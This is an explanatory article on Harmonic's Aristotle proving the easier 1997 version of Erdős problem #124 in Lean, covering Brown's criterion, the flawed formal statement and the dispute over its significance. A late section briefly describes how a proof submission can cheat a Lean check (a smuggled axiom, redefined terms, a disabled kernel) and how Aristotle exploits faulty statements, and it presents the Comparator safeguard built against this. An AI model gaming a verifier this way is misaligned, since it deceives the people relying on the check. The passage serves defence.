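# Harmonic's Aristotle, Erdős problem #124 and the dispute over what was solved

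## The problem, the tool and the run of November 2025

Erdős problem #124, in number theory, concerns which integers can be made by adding distinct powers of a few given whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, published the question in two forms, one harder than the other. In late November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the easier form to Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, and Aristotle produced a complete proof that a computer could check. Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev presented the result as a turning point for mathematics, and others replied that Aristotle had solved a much easier form of the problem. The dispute depends on details of wording, such as whether 1 counts as a power.

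### The website and the word "open"

Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a cash prize attached. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began to collect them for his own use and put the list online. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) counted 565 solved and 652 open problems there in August 2026. Bloom also decides on the most sensible version of a question where Erdős was vague.

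The site lists a problem as "open" if Bloom knows of no solution, so an open problem may never have been attempted or may already have a solution in print. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, and according to Quanta Magazine some of those proofs were already years old when somebody found or verified them. In August 2025 Bloom added a comment thread to each problem, where people now post solutions and argue about them.

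### Two versions of one question

A sum of distinct powers of 3 (1, 3, 9, 27 and so on) is a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1. For example, 37 = 27 + 9 + 1, which is 1101 in base 3. Most integers, including 2, 5 and 6, cannot be written this way. With several bases, one can take one such number from each and add them together. Problem #124 is to determine when these sums include every integer from some point on.

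The proposed answer is a condition on the bases $d_1, \dots, d_r$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{1}{d_i - 1} \ge 1.$$

Repeated bases explain the fractions. Two copies of base 3 reach every positive integer, because a base-3 digit is at most 2 and 2 = 1 + 1. Each copy contributes 1/2 to the sum, for a total of 1. In the same way, $d-1$ copies of base $d$ are enough, each contributing $1/(d-1)$. This argument fails for different bases because their digits don't line up, but the conjecture is that the same threshold holds. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet it exactly, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page of formal statements about the problem, includes Pomerance's observation that if the sum is below 1, infinitely many integers stay out of reach, so no smaller threshold would work.

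In symbols, the aim is to write $n$ as

$$n = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sum_{j \in J_i} d_i^{\,j},$$

where each $J_i$ is a finite set of exponents, so that no power of a given base occurs twice. The two versions differ in which exponents $J_i$ may contain and in what they require of the bases.

The 1996 version comes from *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers*, by Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Li. A sequence of positive integers is complete if every sufficiently large integer is a sum of distinct terms. Their conjecture fixes any $k \ge 1$, allows only exponents of at least $k$, and requires the bases to have greatest common divisor 1. In *On certain positive integer sequences*, Melfi restates it as saying that the powers form a complete sequence if and only if the fractions sum to at least 1 and the bases share no common factor. Melfi also reports that Graham told him the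 set of bases has to be finite, which the original text does not make explicit, and constructs infinite sets for which the conjecture fails.

The 1997 version comes from two problem collections that Erdős wrote alone, published the year after his death. This version has no condition on common factors, and its natural reading allows the exponent 0, so every base supplies a 1.

That free 1 makes a large difference. With the bases 3, 4 and 7 and no 1s, the numbers 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 and 15 can't be formed. Adding a 1 from each base closes those gaps. Without the 1s, common factors also matter. The even bases 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 pass the threshold, with a total of about 1.02, but their remaining powers are all even, so no odd number is a sum of them. The 1996 version therefore has to exclude such sets, while the 1997 version can include them because its seven 1s make odd sums possible.

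### Lean and Formal Conjectures

Aristotle worked from a statement in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical claims and their proofs, rather than from the English and notation above. A small core program, the kernel, checks each step of a Lean proof and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. A claim without a proof carries the placeholder "sorry", and proving the claim means replacing that word with code the kernel accepts. The kernel checks only the logic, so a person has to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

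The statement of #124 came from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of problems in Lean that Google DeepMind opened in May 2025. By late 2026 it held 7,559 statements, 1,642 of them open research problems, according to the project's own account, *Formal Conjectures* (2026). Errors in the statements are routine, and the maintainers had by then corrected 291 cases in which the Lean text did not capture the intended mathematics. In 252 of these, the informal wording was fine and the error was introduced in translation, for example through a misplaced bracket or a missing condition. Only 16 came from a fault in the informal source. Automated provers find many of these errors, since a suspiciously quick proof or disproof often means that the statement is wrong.

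### How Aristotle looks for a proof

*Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) described the system in October 2025, about a month before the run. The system has a search engine for Lean proofs, a layer of informal reasoning on top of it, and a separate solver for plane geometry, which is irrelevant to #124.

The search treats proving as a game. A position consists of the statements left to prove and the assumptions available. A move is a short piece of Lean code that either closes the position or turns it into one or more new ones. Splitting a proof into two cases, for instance, leaves two positions that both need a proof. A large language model suggests moves and estimates how promising each position is. The search focuses on the most promising move and then on the hardest position that move leaves, because the move fails if any of its resulting positions is unprovable. It merges positions that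 differ only superficially. It can also try to disprove individual goals, which cuts off dead ends and exposes false statements.

The informal layer breaks a big goal into smaller ones. The model drafts a proof in ordinary language, reorganizes it into a chain of lemmas with very short proofs, and translates the lemma statements into Lean. The search engine then tries to prove them. If the main theorem is still unproved, the model keeps the lemmas that were proved, writes new ones, and repeats the process. At large scale, Harmonic also retrains the model between rounds on its own attempts at the problem. The drafts often contain mistakes, but these do limited harm because nothing counts as solved until Lean has checked the whole proof.

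With this design, Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, after people had translated all six problem statements into Lean by hand. Another of the Harmonic Team's results, on chapters from Terence Tao's Lean-based analysis textbook, is closer to what happened with #124. Aristotle found four exercises that were false as written and proved two others without using one of the given assumptions.

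### The run

Alexeev gave Aristotle the Formal Conjectures statement of #124 and no hint of a proof. The Lean text mistakenly required the fractions to sum to exactly 1 instead of at least 1, which made the theorem much weaker. It covers 3, 4 and 7, but not 3, 4 and 5, whose fractions sum to 13/12 and have no subset that sums to 1. *Formal Conjectures* describes the slip as "an unintended extra hypothesis" and notes that Aristotle's proof did not rely on it.

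Alexeev corrected the condition to "at least 1", and Aristotle proved the corrected statement too. Alexeev then removed restrictions he thought unnecessary. The website's version requires distinct bases in increasing order, each at least 3, and covers only sufficiently large integers. Alexeev let the bases repeat, allowed the base 2, and extended the statement to all integers. Aristotle proved this as well, making three theorems: the statement as Alexeev found it, the corrected one, and the general one, his favourite. The search took about six hours, and Lean's check of the result took about one minute.

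The general theorem is short enough to read clause by clause (with $r$ for the number of bases, as above):

1. Take any number $r$ and any list of $r$ natural numbers $d_1, \dots, d_r$. Nothing requires them to differ.
2. Suppose each $d_i$ is at least 2. This keeps the fractions from dividing by zero.
3. Suppose the fractions $1/(d_i - 1)$ sum to at least 1.
4. Then for every natural number $n$ there is a list of natural numbers $a_1, \dots, a_r$
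5. such that each $a_i$ has only the digits 0 and 1 in base $d_i$,
6. and $n = a_1 + \dots + a_r$.

*Erdős Problem 124 (Solved Variant)*, a separate Lean treatment of the same result by the GitHub user cameronfreer, states the theorem in the same way. The fourth clause is stronger than what Erdős asked, since it covers every $n$ from 0 upward rather than only sufficiently large $n$. The fifth clause matches the 1997 version, because it allows a number with digits 0 and 1 to end in a 1, and that final digit represents the power $d_i^0$. The 1996 version would require each $a_i$ to end in at least $k$ zeros, and the theorem as it stands would then fail for $n = 1$.

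Erdős asked the question, Bloom catalogued it, and a contributor to Formal Conjectures wrote it in Lean. Alexeev chose the problem, noticed the wrong condition and decided which assumptions to try dropping. Aristotle found the argument and wrote it in Lean for each of the three statements. The argument is short and close to Brown's criterion, a known test for complete sequences.

By the morning of 30 November the news had reached the Lean community's chat forum, in Anh Nguyễn's thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician prominent in that community, asked people to check two things before "everyone goes crazy": that the Lean statement was faithful to what Erdős had asked, and that nobody had already solved the problem. Something in DeepMind's version seemed off to him. About two and a half hours later, Bloom replied that the proof was correct and settled a question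 Erdős had asked in at least one source. He added that there were two versions of the problem, and that the solution appeared to have no bearing on the harder one, from the original paper.

Nobody had caught this earlier because the website had a single entry for both versions, which listed the 1996 paper as a reference but stated the problem in the 1997 wording. Lean could not have exposed the mismatch, since both versions are well-formed mathematical statements. On 1 December 2025 Bloom revised the entry to split the problem in two, recording the version with exponent 0 as solved and keeping #124 marked open because of the 1996 version. Google DeepMind has since divided its Lean entry the same way. One theorem allows exponent 0, and its solution is credited to "Boris Alexeev using Aristotle". The other requires exponents of at least $k$, for every $k \geq 1$, and bases with no common factor,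 and is attributed only to the four people who conjectured it.

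## How the proof works and why it stops short of the harder version

Aristotle's proof combines an old test for lists of numbers with a short estimate showing that the powers in #124 pass it. Both parts use only school algebra. The estimate works because the list of powers includes a 1 for each base, and the 1996 version excludes those 1s.

### Brown's criterion

J. L. Brown published the test in 1961. Take a list of positive integers in nondecreasing order, $t_1 \le t_2 \le t_3 \le \dots$. A value may occur several times, and a sum may use each occurrence once. Write $S_n$ for the sum of the first $n$ terms. Every positive integer is then a sum of terms from the list if and only if $t_1 = 1$ and

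$$t_{n+1} \le S_n + 1 \quad \text{for every } n \ge 1.$$

*Completeness of Positive Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bołdyriew, Haviland and colleagues, 2020) uses the test in this form and calls a list "complete" only if it gives every positive integer. The 1996 conjecture uses a looser sense that allows finitely many exceptions, so a list can fail Brown's test and still be complete in that sense.

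The condition is necessary because if the next term were larger than $S_n + 1$, then $S_n + 1$ could not be formed as a sum. The first $n$ terms add up to only $S_n$, and every later term would be larger than $S_n + 1$.

The other direction is an induction. The first term gives 0 (by leaving it out) and 1. Suppose the first $n$ terms give every integer from 0 to $S_n$. Adding $t_{n+1}$ to each of those sums gives every integer from $t_{n+1}$ to $t_{n+1} + S_n$. Since $t_{n+1}$ is at most $S_n + 1$, the two ranges leave no gap, and the first $n+1$ terms give every integer from 0 to $S_{n+1}$. The totals grow without limit, so this range eventually includes any given nonnegative integer.

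No list that passes the test can grow faster than the powers of 2, each of which equals the sum of all earlier ones plus 1.

### The argument

Let $d_1, \dots, d_r$ be bases, each at least 2, whose fractions $1/(d_i - 1)$ sum to at least 1. The proof lists all powers of these bases, including $d_i^0 = 1$ for each base, in nondecreasing order as $t_1 \le t_2 \le \cdots$. If two bases share a power, both copies stay in the list. The first $r$ terms are ones, so $t_1 = 1$.

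Now stop after any $n$ terms. For each base, let $d_i^{e_i}$ be the first power that has not yet appeared. The powers of $d_i$ that have appeared form a geometric series:

$$1 + d_i + \dots + d_i^{\,e_i - 1} = \frac{d_i^{\,e_i} - 1}{d_i - 1}.$$

Let $M$ be the smallest of the unused powers $d_1^{e_1}, \dots, d_r^{e_r}$. Because the list is in order, $M$ is the next term, $t_{n+1}$. Every $d_i^{e_i}$ is at least $M$, so

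$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{d_i^{\,e_i} - 1}{d_i - 1} \;\ge\; (M-1)\sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{1}{d_i - 1} \;\ge\; M - 1.$$

Therefore $t_{n+1} \le S_n + 1$, and by Brown's criterion every positive integer is a sum of terms from the list. Grouping the chosen powers by base gives one number for each base, and that number has only the digits 0 and 1 when written in that base.

This completes the proof, which uses the condition on the fractions only once, in the last inequality. The proof doesn't involve common factors or depend on whether the bases differ, which is why Alexeev could drop so many restrictions from the formal statement.

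The separate Lean version by cameronfreer, written with AI assistance, uses the same argument in about 1,100 lines. It handles base 2 separately, since every $n$ is then a sum of distinct powers of 2, and it builds any $n$ up to $r$ out of 1s. For larger $n$ it collects the powers no bigger than $n$, shows that they total at least $n$, and applies a finite form of Brown's criterion. One lemma shows that the smallest base is at most $r + 1$, which the criterion requires because that base is the next term after the $r$ ones. If every base were at least $r + 2$, each fraction would be at most $1/(r+1)$, and $r$ of them would sum to less than the required 1.

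### The bases 3, 4 and 7

The bases 3, 4 and 7 are a good example because they meet the threshold exactly. The second row of the table gives the largest value that Brown's criterion permits for each term, which is the sum of the earlier terms plus 1.

| Term | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 16 | 27 | 49 | 64 | 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 18 | 27 | 43 | 70 | 119 | 183 |

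After the term 27, for instance, the first unused powers are 81, 64 and 49. The formula gives $S_9 = 80/2 + 63/3 + 48/6 = 40 + 21 + 8 = 69$, so the next term can be at most 70, and it is 49. The terms later triple from 81 to 243, but those up to 81 total 263, so 243 is within the limit of 264.

The criterion also supports a simple recipe for finding a sum: take the largest unused term that fits, subtract it, and repeat. For 100 this gives 81, then 16 from the remaining 19, then 3:

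$$100 = 81 + 16 + 3.$$

Base 3 contributes 84 (10010 in base 3), base 4 contributes 16 (100 in base 4), and base 7 contributes nothing.

### Without the 1s

If the exponents start at $k = 1$, the mildest case of the 1996 version, the same three bases give a list that begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49. This list fails Brown's test at the first term. The failure would be harmless if 1 and 2 were the only integers missed, because the 1996 version covers only sufficiently large integers.

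The number 15 can't be made either. The terms 3, 4, 7 and 9 total 23, so whenever some of them sum to $x$, the others sum to $23 - x$. No selection gives 8, so none gives 15, and the next term, 16, is too big to use. The same kind of check rules out 51, 70 and 82.

In the estimate, each base has lost its 1, so the total drops by $r$:

$$S_n \ge M - 1 - r.$$

Brown's criterion requires a sum of at least $M - 1$. The conjecture covers every $k$, and for a general $k$ the shortfall is $\sum_i (d_i^{\,k} - 1)/(d_i - 1)$. For bases 3, 4 and 7, that is 3 when $k = 1$, 17 when $k = 2$ and 91 when $k = 3$.

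If the fractions sum to more than 1, the surplus grows with $M$ and eventually outweighs the fixed shortfall, so Brown's inequality holds from some point on. But that does not guarantee that every large integer is a sum of distinct terms. For example, the bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 have fractions that sum to about 1.046. Without the 1s, every term above 130 satisfies the inequality. Yet every sum is a multiple of 3, so two thirds of the integers are never reached.

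The harder version lacks a starting point for the induction. Suppose the sums of a few small terms include $L$ consecutive integers, and the next term is at most $L$. Adding that term then lengthens the stretch by the term's size, as in Brown's proof. The 1s provide such a stretch beginning at 0. Without them, one has to find a stretch elsewhere and show that it is long enough for every later term.

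Requiring the bases to have no common factor removes the obstacle of remainders. No prime then divides all the bases, and sums of their powers reach every remainder on division by any number. What remains is a problem about spacing, and it is sharpest when the fractions sum to exactly 1. For 3, 4 and 7 with $k = 1$, let $3^a$, $4^b$ and $7^c$ be the first unused powers and $M$ the smallest of them. A little algebra gives

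$$S_n - M = \frac{3^a - M}{2} + \frac{4^b - M}{3} + \frac{7^c - M}{6} - 4.$$

The margin comes entirely from the gaps between the next powers. Just before 243, when the next powers are 243, 256 and 343, the margin is 17. If large powers of 3, 4 and 7 ever fell within a few units of one another, it would vanish. A proof along these lines therefore needs to bound how close powers of different numbers can come, which Aristotle's argument does not require.

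Removing the 1s is one case of a broader question about how many terms a complete list can lose and stay complete. Jesse Geneson (2026) answers part of it in *Deletion thresholds and exponential examples for complete sequences*. Removing any one power of 2 from 1, 2, 4, 8, … leaves infinitely many gaps. The Fibonacci list 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, … still gives every integer after losing any one term, but removing any two leaves infinitely many gaps. Geneson settled Erdős problem #348 by proving that if a list stays complete after every loss of two terms, then for every larger number k, it also stays complete after some loss of k terms.

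The step from "every integer" to "every sufficiently large integer" was the hard part there as well. Another mathematician, van Doorn, had already shown that no such list gives every positive integer. To exclude lists that miss only finitely many, Geneson needed a new theorem about where gaps can lie. It applies to a complete list whose margin $S_n - t_{n+1}$ grows without limit. For such a list there is a fixed number $T$ such that, once $N is large, the first $N$ terms give every integer from $T$ to $S_N - T$. The gaps therefore lie near the two ends and mirror each other. Because the theorem assumes completeness, it can't prove the 1996 conjecture.

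### What is known of the 1996 version

Before 1996, mathematicians knew how to get complete sequences from mixed products $a^s b^t$, where $a$ and $b$ have no common factor, even with the small exponents excluded. Burr and colleagues asked the same question about pure powers, which provide far fewer terms, and proved their conjecture for the bases 3, 4 and 7. Google DeepMind records that result in a form that allows the final digit to be 1. Aristotle's general theorem includes this form as a special case, but not the result without the 1s.

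The 1996 paper also reports Pomerance's observation that the fractions of a finite set of bases must sum to at least 1. For the bases 3 and 4, they sum to only 5/6. The powers $3^5 = 243$ and $4^4 = 256$ are close together, and all the smaller powers, including the 1s, total 121 + 85 = 206, so no sum equals any integer from 207 to 242. For any finite set of bases and any percentage, however small, there are arbitrarily large numbers $M$ with a power of each base within that percentage of $M$. The powers smaller than these total about $M \sum_i 1/(d_i - 1)$. If the fractions sum to less than 1, this total falls short of $M$ by a fixed proportion, leaving a gap of integers with no representation. The argument allows the 1s, so it applies to both versions.

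Counting the integers that the bases 3 and 4 do reach is also hard. Erdős asked for a proof that the $m$-th such integer is at most a constant times $m$, which would mean that the sums make up a positive share of all integers. The best bound Melfi could report in 2004 was a constant times $m^{1.0353}$.

In Melfi's infinite counterexamples, the sum of the fractions can be as small as one likes while the powers still form a complete sequence for every $k$. The construction has three steps:

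1. Choose a prime $p$ and take as bases all the numbers $n^2 p$, for $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, together with $p + 1$.
2. The $k$-th power of $n^2 p$ is $n^{2k} p^k$. By a 1948 theorem of Sprague, every sufficiently large integer is a sum of distinct $2k$-th powers. Multiplying through by $p^k$ gives every sufficiently large multiple of $p^k$.
3. Infinitely many powers of $p + 1$ leave remainder 1 on division by $p^k$. Adding the right number of them produces any remainder, and the multiples from step 2 supply the rest.

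The fractions sum to $1/p + \sum_n 1/(n^2 p - 1)$, which tends to 0 as $p$ grows. The trick needs infinitely many $k$-th powers, but a finite set of bases has only one for each base. The examples therefore do not affect the intended conjecture, and Melfi described the finite case as open.

Bloom last revised the website entry on 1 December 2025, and this is the latest dated confirmation that the finite case was still open. Cameronfreer's description of the Lean version also calls it open, and Google DeepMind's entry names no solver, but neither is dated. None of the three establishes the status of the 1996 version in December 2026, so it may have been solved since.

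## Breakthrough or easy exercise: the two readings and where they part

Neither side disputed that Aristotle's proof was correct. They disagreed about how much it mattered, partly because they described the solved problem differently.

### The case for a milestone

Vlad Tenev announced the result on X at the end of November 2025. He wrote that "vibe proving" had arrived, by which he meant giving an AI a problem and letting it do the work. He said Aristotle had proved #124 without human help, and that the problem had been open for nearly 30 years, since the 1996 paper. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* (2025) quotes his forecast that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute". Tenev had a commercial interest in that forecast, since Harmonic had recently raised $120 million to build its mathematical models.

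Still, much of the announcement was accurate. Erdős had published the question, nobody knew of an answer, and Aristotle found a complete proof within hours. Even Terence Tao, who thought the problem much easier than it looked, wrote that the tool had found the solution "autonomously".

Kevin Buzzard's first comments in Nguyễn's thread also partly supported the milestone reading. He wrote that solving an Erdős problem, even one few people have thought about, is a bigger deal than solving a random question from an obscure paper. He added that if the Lean statement was faithful to Erdős's idea and the literature contained no solution, this was "a very rare event". Buzzard wrote this before Bloom explained that the problem had two versions.

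A mathematician on the problem's forum page gave another defense of the result. This person wrote that basic ideas turn up in many places and that people often fail to see that an idea applies in a new setting, but machines don't have that difficulty. The mathematician had once thought briefly about #124 and missed the connection to Brown's criterion, which now seemed obvious. That experience makes the defense more persuasive than a general claim about machines.

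Relying on a test from 1961 does not make a result minor. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a set of open problems for testing AI systems, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) observe that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famously hard problem may be solved by a small change to a known method.

### The case for an easy exercise

Bloom first responded on the forum with congratulations: "This is quite something, congratulations to Boris and Aristotle!" But the proof puzzled him. It looked like a contestant's answer to a mathematics competition problem, and he thought that if something so simple worked, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li would surely have spotted it. Normally he would have suspected a hidden mistake, but he could see none, and Lean had accepted the proof. He concluded that perhaps the real difficulty of the 1996 conjecture lay in removing the 1s and adding the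 condition on common factors. He planned to keep the problem open on his site, with the wording changed.

Alexeev agreed with that plan. He said Aristotle had used an "olympiad-style proof" to solve "a" version of the problem, but not "the" version.

Bloom was more critical on X and in Nguyễn's thread, once the announcement had spread. He mainly argued that the solution was short and easy in hindsight, which put the problem at the level of competitions, where AI had already done well. He thought people should therefore view the result as on a par with those successes "rather than anything new". He also stressed that Aristotle had solved only the easier version of the problem. He said he would not be surprised if that version had once appeared in a competition, without Erdős's name, and so entered Aristotle's training data. He doubted that anyone had seriously tried to solve the problem, and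 said he had not tried himself but had just copied it onto the site and moved on.

Tao described #124 as an example of a new kind of "low-hanging fruit", problems that are unexpectedly easy because their statements contain a technical flaw. He wrote that Erdős had posed the problem in three papers but "omitted a key hypothesis" in two of them, so that the answer followed from Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this until Alexeev tried Aristotle on the problem.

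The shortness of the proof is weak evidence that the problem was easy. Buzzard thought it unlikely that most interesting problems have very short solutions, and cited a theorem of logic that some provable statements have proofs enormously longer than the statements. James Hanson replied in the same thread that this theorem concerns statements mathematicians would normally call manufactured, and that nothing rules out a three-page elementary proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Timothy Chow added that many papers in technical fields settle difficult problems with a short, ingenious argument from standard tools.

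A better reason for calling the problem easy is that the proof needs only a known test and a sum of geometric series. The forum user tsaf wrote a very short version in ordinary language, and Bloom invited readers to judge the difficulty from that.

Bloom acknowledged in his own forum comment that the comparison with competitions is imperfect, because a contestant knows that a short solution exists and someone reading a list of open problems doesn't. That knowledge may matter for AI systems too. Quanta Magazine reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little headway on an Erdős problem when they told it that the answer was unknown, so they had to prompt it to treat the problem as easier than it was.

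So Bloom's rating fits the finished argument better than it fits the search. But a system that could already solve five of six Olympiad problems should be able to solve an open problem of similar difficulty. Joseph Myers, another participant in the thread, thought it fairly clear that the easier unsolved problems overlap in difficulty with the harder competition problems. On that view, #124 was a new use of an ability Aristotle had already shown.

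### Which version Erdős meant

Aristotle solved the 1997 version of the problem, which counts as a real, though minor, Erdős problem if Erdős wanted to know the answer to it as well as to the 1996 version. If he meant only the 1996 version, Aristotle solved a problem created by a misprint.

There is good evidence that Erdős was interested in the harder question in 1996. The earlier result that Burr and colleagues set out to extend already excluded small exponents, so leaving out the small powers was part of the problem from the start. Their proof for the bases 3, 4 and 7 would also have taken only a few lines if 1s had been allowed. Since Erdős cited their paper when he posed the question again in 1997, a reader could reasonably assume that he was repeating the same conjecture and had carelessly shortened it.

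The missing condition on common factors, however, suggests that the 1997 wording was deliberate. The conjecture needs that condition only when the 1s are excluded. Without it, the 1997 wording makes sense if the 1s are allowed but has an obvious counterexample if they are not. If the wording was an accident, Erdős would have had to drop two related requirements from the 1996 conjecture, the exclusion of the 1s and the condition on common factors.

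That is suggestive, but it isn't proof. Someone summarizing a conjecture from memory might well drop all its technical conditions at once. The same wording appears in two collections, but that adds little evidence, since an author can repeat a mistake from one list of problems in the next.

Tao's phrase "a key hypothesis" needs careful reading, because restoring the condition on common factors would not by itself make the 1997 version harder. Aristotle's proof works with or without that condition. The difficulty comes from the other missing condition, which excludes small powers.

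Bloom considered whether Erdős knew the easy argument, had the hard version in mind, and "simply miswrote" it in the later collections. Bloom called this pure speculation and gave a reason to doubt it, which was that four authors who knew of such a simple solution would probably have mentioned it in their paper. Their silence is weak evidence that they had overlooked it. Bloom also noted that Erdős had missed easy solutions before. If he missed this one, he could have meant to ask the easier question.

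Both accounts fit the texts. Erdős died before the two collections appeared, so he couldn't correct or explain them. The evidence supports treating the 1996 version as the main problem, but it doesn't settle whether the 1997 wording was a mistake.

Bloom's site still needs a rule for problems that contain several candidate questions. For their benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom choose the question that best captures the problem's "spirit", which is usually the hardest. Keeping #124 open follows the same principle. This is a sensible editorial choice, because the 1996 version is the mathematically difficult one.

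Whatever Erdős intended, Tenev's announcement was wrong on one point. It named the 1996 paper as the source of the conjecture, but Aristotle did not prove that paper's conjecture. Alexeev's original claim was more careful. Mindplex quotes him as saying he had a faithful formalization of "(a strengthening of) the conjecture stated on this page", which was true of the web page. Tenev's mistake was easy to make, because the page listed the 1996 paper among its references.

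### Whether the proof was new

Literature searches found no earlier solution of the 1997 version. Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google, also failed to reproduce the proof. A strong system might be expected to produce it if the solution were common in the text that AI companies collect for training, but one system's failure is weak evidence of what was in another's training data, because systems differ in their training and in how they search.

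The failed literature searches are stronger evidence, though experience with other Erdős problems suggests caution. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a solution to problem #333 that he believed was the first a language model had found fully autonomously to an Erdős problem no human had solved. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. In January 2026, Tao wrote that for most of the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, somebody had later found a solution in the literature.

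The kind of source Bloom had in mind, a competition problem about sums of powers, would be especially hard to search for because it might not mention Erdős, complete sequences or Brown's criterion. TongKe Xue, a participant in Nguyễn's thread, asked whether anyone could measure how close Aristotle's proof was to the nearest proof in its training data. Outsiders can't measure this because the companies keep that data private.

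Adamczewski and Bloom, following Tao, describe a spectrum of novelty that runs from reproducing a published solution to recombining known techniques in ways that count as legitimate research. On the available evidence, #124 belongs toward the second end, because Aristotle used a standard method to prove a theorem with no known earlier proof. Nobody has shown that Aristotle had already been exposed to the argument, though people outside Harmonic can't rule this out.

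Tao's comments on the later solution of problem #728, in January 2026, are a useful standard for comparison. He called it a milestone because AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, the solution was in the "spirit" of the problem as the website's community had reconstructed it, and no one had found the same result in print. Similar results by similar methods did exist, but Tao did not treat them as disqualifying. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) credits a forum user, KoishiChan, with the literature search and Tao with finding further related work, so people had looked for precedents with some care.

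By this standard, #124 does well on autonomy and, as far as anyone knows, on the literature, but falls short on the spirit of the problem. Its standing therefore depends more on the choice between the two versions than on the doubts about training data.

### What "open for nearly 30 years" shows

The phrase "open for nearly 30 years" is literally true of the 1996 version, which was still open after Aristotle's run. Aristotle solved an easier version that was about 28 years old. The one-year difference hardly matters, but the phrase also suggests that mathematicians had kept trying and failing, and there is little sign of that for the easier version.

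Bloom described the two 1997 collections as reasonably obscure. His website brought the problem to a wider audience, but the site was less than three years old. The only known attempt was by the forum mathematician who had thought about the problem briefly. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li worked on a closely related question but left no record of the easy argument. They may have missed it or thought it too simple to write down.

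Some people who read Tao's assessment online called it unfair, arguing that the problem had been there for anyone to solve and that many discoveries look easy only in hindsight. That is a reasonable warning against judging difficulty from a finished proof, but a problem's history is separate evidence that doesn't depend on hindsight. Adamczewski and Bloom contrast the obscure, forgotten questions that AI often solved with famous ones, such as the unit distance problem, that had already been the subject of numerous papers and partial results. The 1997 version of #124 was one of the forgotten questions.

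It is hard to judge a system from one success without also knowing how often it failed. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint about AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Tenev did not say in his announcement how many other open problems Aristotle had tried. By 2 December Aristotle had solved a second one, #481, and Andy Jiang asked in Nguyễn's thread why nobody was running the whole collection. Bloom assumed that people were, but wrote that each problem took a few hours and that AI would contribute nothing new on almost all of them at that point. He placed both solved problems "definitely on the easy end", but added that he did not mean to diminish the accomplishments.

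The problem's neglect can also count in the result's favour. A participant whose account has since been deleted argued in the thread that one of AI's largest advantages is that it can work tirelessly on problems people won't spend time on. Removing the easy problems also leaves a list with a higher share of interesting ones. When Bloom built the site, according to Quanta Magazine, he wanted to see whether modern techniques could clear up the more obscure questions and leave a core of difficult ones. Aristotle's proof did this on a small scale for #124 by separating the easy question from the hard one.

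### What a Lean check settles

*Accelerating mathematics*, an essay on AI and proof checkers, puts the case for Lean strongly: if the code compiles, "the argument is complete and correct", even if it is also amateurish or needlessly convoluted. Adamczewski and Bloom are more guarded, because they had to design a test that a system could not cheat. A Lean file can compile while assuming the result as an axiom, redefining a term on which the statement depends, or switching off the kernel's check. They therefore use a separate program, Comparator, which does three things:

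1. It confirms that the submitted theorem is identical to a trusted copy, including every definition the statement uses.
2. It rejects any axiom beyond Lean's standard three.
3. It runs the whole proof through the kernel again from the beginning.

One then has to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which Comparator runs.

These technical worries are minor for #124, because the argument is short enough to check by hand. The Lean check was still valuable on the first day. Bloom suspected that such a simple proof hid a mistake, and without Lean he and others might have spent days looking for one. Instead, they could turn almost at once to the theorem's exact statement and the origin of the question.

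Lean can't answer those questions. Google DeepMind's current file states both versions of #124, and the kernel would accept a valid proof of either.

By early October 2025, a maintainer of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, had warned Aristotle's users about this kind of risk. The maintainer wrote that Aristotle would exploit errors in their formal statements, and that a very short proof of a difficult problem might mean that the assumptions contradicted one another. The assumptions in #124 were consistent, and the discrepancy that mattered was between the website and the 1996 paper. Finding it required reading the paper, because comparing the Lean code with the web page would not have revealed it.

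People went back to the sources because the proof was surprisingly short, and they found that the problem existed in two versions. Some commenters credited formalization with exposing the difference, arguing that nobody had seen it clearly until someone restated the problem in Lean. That is only partly right, because the Lean statement was public before the run and nobody had noticed the discrepancy.

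Similar ambiguities have come up since. Adamczewski and Bloom mention problem #741, where an AI agent disproved the statement under one meaning of "density" and proved it under another, while a third reading remained open. Even if both of the agent's proofs are valid, a person still has to decide whether the problem was solved.

Myers thought such cases showed that dividing problems into solved and unsolved was too simple. A problem may be unsolved because it is hard, because nobody has spent much time on it, or because nobody who tried knew the key result. Taken literally, it may also be much easier than its author intended. He suggested running an AI system on every statement in Formal Conjectures as of a fixed date, publishing the failures and faulty statements along with the successes, and repeating the test as the systems improved.

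## What each side expected of AI mathematics and what happened by December 2026

Tenev used #124 to make a forecast, and the events of 2026 are a fair test of it. Bloom and most of the other critics were describing what AI could do at the time, so their claims have to be tested against what AI achieved in December 2025.

### Forecasts of bigger results

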